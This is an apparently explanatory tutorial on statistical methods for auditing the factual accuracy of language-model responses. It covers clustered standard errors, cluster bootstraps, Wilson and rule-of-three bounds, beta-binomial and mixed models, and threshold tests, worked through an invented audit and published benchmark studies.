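Suppose the errors per person are the same as the errors per response in the invented audit, and the ten questions have 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 errors. Clustering by person alone gives a standard error of 5.2 points, and clustering by person and also by question gives 6.2. Clustering by each combination of person and question would be a mistake, because each combination contains only one claim, so the result would be the naive interval.

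MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the theory is less settled for two groupings than for one. Subtracting the third part can produce a negative variance. Some statisticians avoid this by leaving that part out, which makes the interval wider.

Links between items are often too irregular for this formula. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested how six models answer 959 multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains misleading passages. They grouped questions that shared a US state or an original question into 489 clusters, and resampled those clusters to get their intervals. They then merged clusters that shared documents or sources for their wrong answers, which left 132 groups, and resampled again.

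Some misleading passages were true but about the wrong year, for example. When the prompt also contained the correct passage, models chose the misleading answer 0.9 percentage points more often if such a passage came first. The original interval ran from 0.3 to 1.6 points, but the interval computed with the 132 groups included zero. For false passages, the same effect was 34 points and remained clear with either grouping.

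An auditor who draws queries at random from a log does not need to merge two responses into one cluster just because they cite the same outdated web page, since drawing one query does not make the other more likely to enter the sample. Merging is appropriate if the auditor started from a set of web pages and wrote several queries about each.

### The cluster-robust standard error

For each cluster, let D be the number of correct claims minus the number expected at the audit's overall accuracy. With G clusters and N claims,

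standard error = √(G/(G − 1) × ΣD²)/N

In the invented audit, the expected number is 8.5 correct claims out of 10.

| Wrong claims | Responses | D for each | D², all such responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 22.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 1 | −4.5 | 20.25 |
| 8 | 1 | −6.5 | 42.25 |
| Sum | 20 | | 101.00 |

The standard error is √(20/19 × 101)/200 = 0.052, or 5.2 points.

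Squaring a response's total multiplies each claim's deviation by itself and by the deviation of every other claim in the response. Claims multiplied by themselves contribute 25.5 of the 101, and pairs of claims contribute the other 75.5, which the naive formula omits. The cluster-robust formula makes no assumption about the pattern of correlation within a response, so it works whether errors come from a bad source, from snowballing or from an extractor that lists one fact four times. It assumes that different clusters are independent.

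The factor G/(G − 1) is needed because D compares each response with an average that includes that response. The multiplier should also be larger than 1.96, because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of the standard error. The usual choice comes from the t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For 19 degrees of freedom it is 2.09, so the margin is 10.8 points and the interval runs from 74.2% to 95.8%, compared with 80.1% to 89.9% for the naive interval.

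When every response has the same number of checked claims, the auditor can get this result even more simply by calculating the accuracy of each response and using a spreadsheet to compute an ordinary t interval from the 20 percentages. The percentages have a standard deviation of 23.1 points, so the standard error is 23.1/√20, or 5.2 points.

The t procedure must be run on data with one row per response. Running it on the 200 individual claims gives the naive interval, 80.0% to 90.0%.

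If responses differ in length, the t interval on response accuracies is still right for response-weighted accuracy, but claim-weighted accuracy requires the formula with D.

### What the correction did to three benchmarks

Miller argued for clustered standard errors in language model evaluation using results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each maths problem in several languages. The last column, which is not Miller's, gives the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

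| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times the effective number of questions. It has only three or four questions per passage, while DROP has about 16. Clustering matters little on RACE-H, so someone who looked only at that benchmark might conclude that the correction was not worth making. The invented audit has a ratio of 2.0, close to MGSM's, and both have ten items per cluster.

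Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow. Miller's standard error omits the factor G/(G − 1), and the interval uses 1.96 as the multiplier. These choices make no practical difference with hundreds of clusters, but in the invented audit they give an interval of 75.2% to 94.8%, two percentage points narrower than the t interval.

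### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and measures how much the result varies between samples drawn from it. For the invented audit:

1. List the 20 responses, with the number of checked claims and correct claims in each.
2. Draw 20 responses from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some responses will appear several times and others not at all.
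3. Divide the correct claims in this new sample by all the claims in it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 accuracy figures.
5. Sort the figures. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

Each response stays whole, so the resamples keep whatever correlation exists among its claims. Resampling the 200 claims individually would remove that correlation and reproduce the naive interval.

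The simple bootstrap gives an interval of about 74.5% to 94%. It extends further below 85% than above it because a resample can include the worst response three or four times, which lowers accuracy more than omitting that response raises it. The interval is also about two points narrower than the t interval because the simple bootstrap has no equivalent of the factor G/(G − 1) or the larger multiplier.

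Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an ordinary average. Bootstrapping is more useful when no simple formula exists, for example if the auditor reports the median accuracy of responses or combines weights with a correction for checker errors. The auditor then has to repeat the whole calculation on every resample, including the weights and the correction.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, recommend a more elaborate version for small numbers of clusters. Each resample gives a t-statistic, which is the resample's accuracy minus the original accuracy, divided by the resample's own cluster-robust standard error. The 2.5% and 97.5% points of these t-statistics replace −2.09 and 2.09. As the number of clusters grows, the errors of this "studentized" interval shrink faster than those of an interval based on the normal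 distribution.

Studentizing matters for the invented audit because response accuracies are skewed, with most near 100% and a few very low. An audit that draws none of the very low ones overestimates accuracy and gives too narrow an interval, so the true value tends to lie below it. An approximate correction for this skewness, using the 20 accuracies, moves the interval to roughly 72% to 92%. The same kind of approximation suggests that the ordinary t interval would contain the true value in about 92% of such audits, somewhat short of 95% but far better than the naive interval's 67%.

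### Few clusters and very unequal ones

No number of clusters guarantees a good interval. MacKinnon and colleagues say that the usual cluster-robust method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 or more in bad ones. It is least reliable when one or two clusters dominate.

In the earlier example of 20 responses, ten have 4 claims, six have 10 and four have 25. One of the long responses has an eighth of all the claims but 20 of the audit's 30 errors. It lowers the overall accuracy to 85%, from 94.3% for the other 19 responses.

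The usual formula compares the bad response with the full sample's accuracy of 85%, which gives a shortfall of 16.25 correct claims. Compared with the rest of the sample, the shortfall is 18.6. The usual formula therefore understates how unusual the response is, and its standard error is too small.

Econometricians call the usual estimator CV1. Two alternatives, CV2 and CV3 (or CR2 and CR3 in some software), enlarge each cluster's deviation according to its size. CV3 is equivalent to a jackknife, the leave-one-out method used earlier for ρ. CV2 makes a smaller adjustment, and auditors usually combine it with degrees of freedom calculated from the data. For a simple average, the two variances are:

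CV2 = Σ[D²/(1 − m/N)]/N²

CV3 = (G − 1)/G × Σ[D²/(1 − m/N)²]/N²

Here m is the number of claims in the cluster. In the example the results are:

| Method | Standard error (points) | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.5 | 199 | 1.97 | 80.0% to 90.0% |
| CV1 | 8.6 | 19 | 2.09 | 67.0% to 103.0% |
| CV2 | 9.0 | 11 | 2.19 | 65.3% to 104.7% |
| CV3 | 9.3 | 19 | 2.09 | 65.5% to 104.5% |

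The next part deals with the impossible upper limits, which are a separate problem. CV2 has about 11 degrees of freedom instead of 19 because a few long responses supply most of the information about the variance.

When all clusters are the same size, the three estimators are identical for a simple average, and the degrees of freedom are exactly G − 1. Checking the same number of claims in every response therefore avoids most of these problems, at least for response-weighted accuracy.

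The simulation evidence comes from regressions in economics, which are a harder case than averages. According to Cameron and colleagues, standard tests reject a true hypothesis too often when there are between 5 and 30 clusters. In their simulations, tests that should have rejected 5% of the time rejected 10% of the time, and the better bootstraps brought the rate down to 5%. For intervals, this corresponds to raising coverage from 90% to 95%. They also cite a study in which cluster-robust standard errors with ten clusters were 9% to 16% too small.

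MacKinnon and colleagues report a more extreme simulation in which one cluster contained half of the sample. With 201 clusters, tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis nearly 50% of the time, and this over-rejection got worse as the researchers added more small clusters. Clusters this large occur in studies of American company law, because about half of all US corporations are registered in Delaware. An audit that clusters by customer could have one too, if one customer's software generates half of the queries in the log.

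Very small clusters do little harm in themselves. In MacKinnon and colleagues' illustration, a sample with 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like a sample of 25 clusters, while one with 5 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like a sample of 5.

MacKinnon describes the commonly used CV1 as the worst choice, because CV3 standard errors are always larger and almost always give more reliable results. MacKinnon also calls using the normal multiplier of 1.96 "a really bad idea". Even when cluster totals are normally distributed and clusters are equal in size, a nominal 95% interval that uses it covers the true value about 88% of the time with five clusters and 92% with ten.

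The ordinary cluster bootstrap fails in the same situations. In Qiu's tests with templates and repositories, its coverage fell sharply as the number of sources decreased. Unequal cluster sizes cause another problem. In the example above, 36% of resamples omit the bad response and have an accuracy of around 94%. Another 38% include it once, with accuracy around 85%, and those that include it twice have an accuracy of about 77%. The results therefore form separate peaks, depending on how often that one response is drawn. MacKinnon and colleagues treat several peaks as a sign that the bootstrap distribution is probably a poor guide to the real one. A histogram of the 9,999 results is enough to show them.

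For regressions they prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in every simulated sample. To test whether the true accuracy could be, say, 75%, the computer does the following:

1. Calculate how far each response's number of correct claims is above or below what 75% accuracy would predict.
2. For each response, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of that deviation.
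3. Calculate a t-statistic from the new deviations.
4. Repeat many times, and reject 75% if the real t-statistic is more extreme than 95% of the simulated ones.

The interval contains every accuracy that the test does not reject. Cluster sizes stay the same across simulated samples, which helps when they are unequal.

For the invented audit, this method gives an interval of about 74% to 96%, almost the same as the t interval. Its coin tosses make the simulated deviations symmetric, so it does little to account for skewness in the response accuracies. When responses are equally long and a few have very low accuracy, the studentized cluster bootstrap is a better check on the t interval.

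With five clusters, the coin flips can produce only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, too few to estimate a 5% tail well. For 12 clusters or fewer, MacKinnon therefore advises drawing each cluster's multiplier from six possible values instead of flipping a coin. That gives 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, but it adds no information about queries the auditor never asked.

Before relying on any of these methods, the auditor should leave out each cluster in turn and see how much the accuracy changes. Dropping the worst response raises accuracy by about 3 points in the invented audit and by about 9 in the unequal example. The result in the unequal example depends so heavily on one response that no choice of standard error makes that audit very informative.

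### Accuracies near 100%

A t interval extends equally far above and below the estimate, so its upper limit can exceed 100%. Capping that limit at 100% doesn't correct the lower limit, which also tends to be too high.

The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, avoids both problems. For each possible true accuracy, it uses the standard error that such an accuracy would produce and asks whether the observed result would be surprising. A true accuracy of 93% would produce less scatter than one of 75%, so the interval extends further down than up. With n independent observations and z = 1.96, its ends are

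(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)))/(1 + z²/n)

To allow for clustering, the auditor uses the effective sample size as n. For the invented audit, with p = 0.85 and n = 49, the interval is 72.5% to 92.4%. Using n = 200 would give 79.4% to 89.3%, which still ignores the clustering.

The effective sample size is estimated from 20 responses. Replacing 1.96 with 2.09 is a simple way to allow for this, and gives a wider interval of 71.5% to 92.8%. In the unequal example, dividing p(1 − p) by the CV3 variance gives an effective sample size of 15, and the Wilson interval with z = 1.96 is about 60% to 96%.

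Very high accuracies cause further problems because the t interval can extend above 100% and the design effect can depend on whether a few errors are in the same response. Suppose 198 of 200 claims are correct and both errors are in the same response. The cluster-robust standard error is 1.0 point, and the t interval is 96.9% to 101.1%. The design effect is 2.0, so the effective sample size is 99 and the Wilson interval is 94.5% to 99.8%. If the two errors had been in different responses, the design effect would have been slightly below 1, and the effective sample size more than 200.

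Moving one error doubled the apparent amount of information, so two errors are too few to estimate ρ usefully. A larger audit of a similar model is a better source for ρ. With an effective sample size of 49, the interval would be 91.0% to 99.9%. The borrowed ρ is also a guess, because ρ can change with accuracy, but it does not depend on where two errors happened to fall.

### Audits that find no errors

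If all 200 claims are correct, the cluster-robust standard error is zero and every bootstrap resample is 100% accurate, so both methods give an interval from 100% to 100%. The auditor instead needs the upper bound described earlier, which is the highest error rate at which an audit would still have a 5% chance of finding no errors.

If the true error rate is q, n independent claims are all correct with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When an audit finds no errors, setting this probability to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on q, which is almost exactly 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

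| Independent observations | n | 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the claims | 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Effective sample size from the audit with 30 errors | 49 | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Only the responses | 20 | 15% | 13.9% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. A conventional two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in each tail instead, which raises the middle bound from 5.9% to 7.3%.

The 49 has to come from another audit, and using it this way tends to be too cautious, as an earlier section explained. The hierarchical model in the next section provides a Bayesian interval as an alternative.

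The bound of 13.9% holds for any value of ρ. The chance that all ten checked claims in a response are correct cannot be higher than the chance that the first one is, which is 1 − q on average. The chance that all 20 responses are free of errors is therefore at most (1 − q)²⁰. Checking a single claim in each response would have given the same bound. The other 180 checks can lower it only if the auditor assumes something about how correlated the claims are.

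In Nadaf's experiment, none of the 2,100 answers was misaligned after a change to the training procedure. If every answer counts as independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the misalignment rate. Counting the 83 prompts instead gives 3.6%, assuming they are a fair sample of the prompts of interest.

An auditor can use the same calculation to decide how many queries to ask. An audit needs 59 queries with no errors in the checked claims to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, whatever the value of ρ, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

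## Fitting a hierarchical model of claims within responses

A hierarchical model assumes that each response has its own accuracy, drawn from a common distribution, whereas the methods in the previous section make no assumption about how accuracy varies between responses. The model can provide what a standard error can't, such as estimates of a single response's accuracy and of the chance that the next response has no errors, or a sensible interval after an audit that found no errors. But the results depend on the assumed distribution, and 20 responses allow only a rough check of it.

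### A beta distribution of accuracies

The simplest version draws each response's accuracy from a Beta(α, β) distribution, where α and β set the distribution's shape between 0 and 1. Each checked claim in the response is then correct with that probability, independently of the others. The number of correct claims per response therefore has a beta-binomial distribution. Claims from the same response are correlated only because they share an accuracy.

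The average accuracy is p = α/(α + β), and the variance in accuracy between responses is p(1 − p)/(α + β + 1). As before, ρ is this variance divided by p(1 − p):

ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

In the invented audit, p is 0.85 and ρ is 0.343, so α + β = 1/0.343 − 1 = 1.92, which makes α about 1.63 and β about 0.29.

The curve for these values rises throughout the range from 0% to 100%, and steeply at the end. Half of the responses have an accuracy above 95%, and nearly a third are above 99%, while 9% are below 50%. Only about one response in eight has an accuracy between 80% and 90%, so few are close to the audit's headline figure of 85%.

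The fitted curve also predicts how many of the 20 responses should have each number of errors:

| Wrong claims out of 10 | Responses in the audit | Beta-binomial prediction | Prediction if claims were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

The fit is good, although the auditor chose α and β to match the audit's average and ρ, so some agreement was guaranteed.

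A user may care more about the next response than about the average. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* for reporting the probability of no failures over a given number of future tasks, which is how engineers define software reliability. The fitted beta-binomial gives a 54% chance that ten claims from a new response are all correct, compared with 20% if claims are treated as independent.

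### Partial pooling

The worst response in the invented audit had two correct claims out of ten. Its true accuracy is probably somewhat above 20%, because responses that bad are rare and some bad luck probably contributed to the score. The beta-binomial estimate for a response with k correct claims out of m is

(α + k)/(α + β + m)

For the worst response this is 3.63/11.92, or 30%. A response with ten correct claims gets 98%.

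Statisticians call this partial pooling. Each estimate is a weighted average of the response's own score and the overall accuracy, with weight m/(m + α + β) on the response's own score. With ten checked claims (m = 10), that weight is 84%. With three, it is 61%, so a response with all three claims wrong has an estimated accuracy of 33%.

The same method works for topics. If an audit contains only four medical queries, their average is a very noisy estimate of medical accuracy, and pooling it with the other topics usually reduces the error. But if the language model is very inaccurate on a topic, pooling makes its estimated accuracy there too high, especially when the audit has few queries on that topic. An auditor who suspects this should include more queries on the topic.

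### Priors and the credible interval

So far α and β have been single numbers, although 20 responses can't determine them exactly. A Bayesian analysis allows for this uncertainty. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before seeing the data, and updates it with the audit's results to get the posterior. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, so if the model and prior are right, there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy is inside it. A confidence interval from a single audit can't be interpreted this way.

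Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give a short program for this calculation. They write α = dθ and β = d(1 − θ), where θ is the overall accuracy and d is α + β. For an accuracy audit, the steps are:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior.
2. For each pair, calculate the beta-binomial probability of the numbers of correct claims in the audit.
3. Draw 10,000 pairs from that list, with replacement, choosing each pair in proportion to its probability from step 2.
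4. Sort the values of θ. The 2.5% and 97.5% points are the ends of the interval.

Their prior is uniform between 0 and 1 for θ and exponential with mean 1 for d. With this prior, the invented audit has a credible interval of about 70% to 91%, with an average of 82%. With 10,000 draws, the ends of the interval vary by about a percentage point from run to run, so it is worth using more.

The interval is about as wide as the t interval of 74.2% to 95.8%, but lower. The beta distribution can't go above 100%, and the posterior allows that very bad responses may be more common in the log than in this sample.

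The prior for d matters more than it appears to. Because ρ is 1/(d + 1), an exponential prior with mean 1 has a median ρ of 0.59 and gives less than a 1% chance that ρ is below 0.17, the rough value implied by Chakrabarti's LongFact++ results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses an exponential prior with mean 10 for the same quantity in one of its models, giving a median ρ of 0.13. The next table applies both priors to the invented audit and an audit of the same size that found no errors.

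| Prior for α + β | Median ρ before the audit | Median ρ after the audit | Credible interval for accuracy | 95% upper bound on the error rate if all 200 claims are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 70% to 91% | 8.5% |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 73% to 92% | 5% |

With 30 errors, the choice of prior moves the lower limit by three points. With no errors, it moves the upper bound from 5% to 8.5%, because 200 correct claims contain almost no information about how errors cluster. Both upper bounds are well below 13.9%, the bound that holds for any ρ, because of the prior.

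### Does the Bayesian interval have better coverage?

Bowyer and colleagues tested coverage by simulation. They drew 100 values of θ from the uniform prior and generated 200 datasets for each value at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each dataset they drew d from its exponential prior, gave each cluster of questions an accuracy from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), and marked each question in the cluster correct with that probability.

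They compared normal-theory, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without accounting for clustering. They also tested Wilson intervals and another standard method for independent data. Only the Bayesian interval that accounted for clustering had the right coverage at all four sample sizes. Intervals that used Miller's clustered standard error with a multiplier of 1.96 contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

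This is consistent with Miller's evidence for clustered standard errors. Miller's three benchmarks have between 250 and 1,045 clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal-theory intervals work well for evaluations with thousands of questions. An audit with 20 queries is much closer to the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues than to Miller's benchmarks.

The simulation favours the Bayesian method, however, because the data came from the same family of distributions that the method fitted. In further tests, Bowyer and colleagues drew θ from other distributions or fixed it at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and coverage stayed close to the target. But the data were still beta-binomial, and d still came from the exponential distribution that the method used as its prior. A fairer test would use accuracies that don't follow a beta distribution, or clusters with a much smaller ρ.

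The competing intervals were also weak. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available frequentist method for clustered data of this kind, and they did not test the few-cluster corrections from the previous section. A t multiplier with G − 1 degrees of freedom or a studentized cluster bootstrap would have been a stronger comparison, although neither helps when every answer is correct.

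For an audit with 20 queries, it makes sense to compute both the t interval and the credible interval. If they lead to different decisions, the auditor should collect more queries before deciding.

### Working in log-odds

The beta-binomial has one level of clusters and no easy place for predictors such as topic or length. A logistic mixed model has room for both. It works with the log-odds, or logit, of the probability that a claim is correct:

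logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) = μ + u

Here μ is the intercept, shared by all responses, and u is each response's deviation from μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. "Mixed" means the model combines fixed quantities like μ with random ones like u.

Converting the intercept to a percentage gives the accuracy of the median response, not the average accuracy. If μ is 2.5 and τ is 2, the median response (u = 0) has an accuracy of 1/(1 + e^−2.5), or 92%. A response one standard deviation above it is 99% accurate, and a response one standard deviation below it is 62% accurate. Because accuracy falls much further below the median than it rises above it, the average over all responses is only about 83%.

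An auditor who fits this model with standard software and converts the intercept would therefore report 92% for a system that gets about one claim in six wrong. To get the average accuracy, the auditor needs to draw many values of u, convert each μ + u to a probability, and average the probabilities. Dividing μ by √(1 + 0.346τ²) before converting it gives a good approximation. In the example, 2.5/1.54 is 1.62, which converts to 83%.

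The log-odds version of ρ, which earlier sections warned against using in a design effect, is the correlation between the unseen continuous scores of two claims from the same response. Each score is μ + u plus a random term with variance π²/3, or about 3.29, and a claim is correct if its score is above zero. With τ = 2, this ρ is 4/(4 + 3.29), or 0.55. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses this definition to compare software agents.

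The auditor can use the same simulated probabilities to calculate the correlation between the right-or-wrong marks, which is only 0.33. With ten claims per response, that gives a design effect of 4.0, whereas the latent value of 0.55 would give 5.9.

### Queries, responses and claims

If the audit has several responses per query, the formula gets another term:

logit(p) = μ + u (for the query) + v (for the response)

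A high variance for u means that some queries are harder than others. A high variance for v means that the language model does well on one attempt at a query and badly on the next. If both variances are 2, the latent correlation is 4/7.29, or 0.55, between two claims from the same response and 2/7.29, or 0.27, between two claims from different responses to the same query. The variances affect the average accuracy only through their total, which is 4, so it is still 83%.

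The invented audit can estimate only that total, because it has one response per query. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* has a similar problem because the same agent rarely attempted the same task twice. Its analysis therefore can't separate how well an agent suits a particular task from chance variation between attempts. Repeating a random subset of the queries is enough to separate the two.

Keller and colleagues at NIST made this kind of separation for benchmark questions. The language models they tested averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, the models tended to answer each question consistently, but some questions were harder than others. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid, the questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models answered each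 one less consistently. For the same total number of answers, repeating questions would therefore reduce precision less on the fallacies task than on the penguins task.

### What mixed models have added to benchmark results

Keller and colleagues applied logistic-type mixed models to 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of similar questions) were close to the simple averages. Both methods gave valid intervals. Running several trials per question narrowed the intervals for the simple averages, and the mixed models' intervals were narrower still.

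The extra precision depends on the added assumptions being right, as Keller and colleagues point out. Some of it may also come from having 22 language models answer the same questions, which provides a lot of information about each question's difficulty. An audit of one language model with one response per query has no comparable information. In the invented audit, the credible interval is hardly narrower than the t interval.

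In the question-level estimates, chemistry questions were especially hard for these language models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings predicted little. An auditor can use such estimates to find queries to recheck, since a query that every language model fails may have a wrong reference answer.

Luettgau and colleagues directly tested the beta-binomial on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Their data had 11,650 attempts by four language models, some at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the agents succeeded either every time or never. An ordinary binomial model allows too little of this clumping. The beta-binomial model had better predictive accuracy according to WAIC, a measure that penalises models for flexibility. The invented audit has a similar pattern.

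A hierarchical model can change the quantity being estimated. In another of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, but the hierarchical estimate of overall performance was roughly two-thirds, halfway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues describe the pooled figure as an overestimate caused by the larger number of reasoning questions.

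The hierarchical estimate is right if coding and reasoning should count equally. If the questions were a random sample of what users ask, the pooled 78% would be right and the hierarchical estimate would be too low. The auditor has to choose the weights, and fitting a hierarchical model with two domains sets them implicitly.

### When nobody recorded the clusters

Some query sets contain many near-copies but no column identifying the groups. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) try to recover the groups from the text. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and group prompts whose embeddings are close.

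The number of groups is unknown, so the method averages over many possible numbers. Its prior for the number of groups centres on about half the number of prompts. For each possible number, the method forms the groups, gives each a single success rate with a uniform prior, and calculates how well that grouping fits the results. Groupings that fit better get more weight. The overall estimate is the unweighted average of the groups' success rates.

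Llewellyn and colleagues tried the method on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security testing tool, with two small language models and 25 answers per prompt. It reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignored the groups. There were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as groups. They interpret this ratio as the factor by which the usual approach overstates the number of independent samples.

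The true overstatement is probably smaller, because counting groups instead of prompts assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. Llewellyn and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. For groups of equal size, the ratio of prompts to groups is the design effect at ρ = 1.

Their intervals also cover only the groups in the dataset, a narrower target than most audits have. On one set of attacks, the naive interval for the success rate ran from 22% to 40%, while theirs ran from 24% to 28%. Theirs is narrower, even though the method finds fewer independent prompts, because it averages over those groups and doesn't allow for different groups appearing in another sample. With 25 answers per prompt, it can measure those groups very precisely.

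Weighting groups equally can also misrepresent the accuracy users experience. If 30% of a customer's log is near-identical questions about refunds, an unweighted average of groups treats them as one small topic, although the accuracy of those answers affects 30% of users. Similar wording is no reason to merge clusters when queries are drawn at random from a log. Embeddings are more useful for a set that someone wrote or assembled, where an auditor can use them to find, for example, that 100 queries are small variations on 20. The auditor can then read the groups, correct them by hand, and use them as clusters in any of the earlier methods.

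### Checking the fit

A hierarchical model can give a precise-looking interval when something is badly wrong, so the auditor should check it at several points.

Before using the data, the auditor can simulate audits from the prior alone. If most of them have implausible accuracies or clusters, the prior needs changing. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this step, followed by checks on the sampler if the software explores the posterior with Markov chains, which are long sequences of random draws. Several chains with different starting points should agree, with R-hat, the usual measure of agreement, close to 1. The software should also report few or no "divergences", places where the sampler failed to follow the shape of the posterior.

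Passing these checks means that the computation worked. To see whether the model fits, the auditor simulates new audits from the posterior and compares them with the real one. The number of error-free responses and the number of errors in the worst response are useful comparisons because they depend on the ends of the distribution. With the α and β fitted earlier, about half of simulated audits contain a response with eight or more errors, so the worst response in the invented audit is consistent with the model. If errors were independent, fewer than one audit in 5,000 would contain such a response.

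With few queries, the spread between responses is hard to estimate. Five queries provide only five response accuracies, and a non-Bayesian fit will often estimate τ as exactly zero, which gives the naive interval again. A Bayesian fit avoids the zero by relying on the prior, so its interval may mostly reflect what the auditor assumed. If the prior and posterior distributions of ρ are nearly the same, the audit added almost no information about clustering.

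A tight prior can also override clear evidence. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between domains a prior that makes values above 0.2 unlikely. They had thousands of questions per domain, so the estimates for coding and reasoning stayed far apart despite this prior. An auditor who used the same prior for τ, the spread between responses, in the invented audit would conclude that τ is almost certainly below 0.4, although values around 2 fit the data better. The interval would then be nearly as narrow as the naive one.

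As a remedy, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of results. For the invented audit, the two priors in the earlier table give a combined range of 70% to 92%. For an audit with no errors, the same exercise shows how much the bound depends on the prior.

The model also fails when accuracy depends on response length. Suppose half of the responses have 5 claims and are 95% accurate on average, and the other half have 25 claims and are 75% accurate. Response-weighted accuracy is 85% and claim-weighted accuracy is 78%. A beta-binomial that ignores length would give about 84% if ρ is 0.34, because it counts a response with 25 claims only slightly more than one with 5. That is about six points too high as an estimate of the share of all claims that are correct.

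A plot of accuracy against the number of claims per response will usually show whether the two are related. If they are, the auditor can add the number of claims to the logistic model as a predictor, calculate the expected accuracy for each number of claims, and average over the responses in the log. For claim-weighted accuracy, this average weights each response by its number of claims. If the sample has only a few long responses, the estimated effect of length will be imprecise, and one inaccurate long response can account for most of it.

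## Testing against a threshold and comparing two systems

Suppose a company will only use a system whose claims are at least 78% correct. The invented audit found 85%, and the company wants to know whether luck could explain the extra seven points. It can test this by calculating a p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from 78% if the true accuracy were exactly 78%. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the true accuracy isn't 78%.

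| Test | Standard error (points) | Statistic | p, two-sided | p, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, 200 independent claims | 2.9 | z = 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Clustered, 20 responses | 5.2 | t = 1.4 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The binomial test uses the standard error for 200 independent claims at 78% accuracy, √(0.78 × 0.22/200). The clustered test divides the seven-point difference from 78% by the cluster-robust standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. The clustered test does not reject 78% accuracy, which is consistent with the t interval from 74.2% to 95.8%.

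Approval depends on the one-sided p-values because the company only needs evidence that accuracy is above 78%. The system passes the binomial test with either one-sided or two-sided p-values, but it does not pass the clustered test.

### False approvals

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that a model's failure rate is at or above a tolerance. The model passes only if the test rejects that hypothesis, so a false positive means certifying an unreliable model. The significance level caps how often this happens, provided the standard error is right.

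With the invented audit's ρ of 0.34 and ten claims per response, the binomial standard error is half the correct value. A system whose accuracy is exactly 78% would then pass a one-sided test at the 5% level about 21% of the time. A system with 75% accuracy would pass about 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% if claims were independent. If a developer can resubmit the same system with fresh queries until it passes, a system at exactly 78% has a 69% chance of passing within five attempts, compared with 23% under a valid 5% test.

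With 20 queries, the clustered test also gives too many false approvals, because response accuracies are skewed. If they follow a beta distribution, the false approval rate is roughly 8% instead of 5%. Medical researchers have a similar problem with trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* judged 64 of 99 such trials to be at risk of too many false positives. Fourteen did not report accounting for clusters, and the other 50 had fewer than 40 clusters and reported no small-sample correction.

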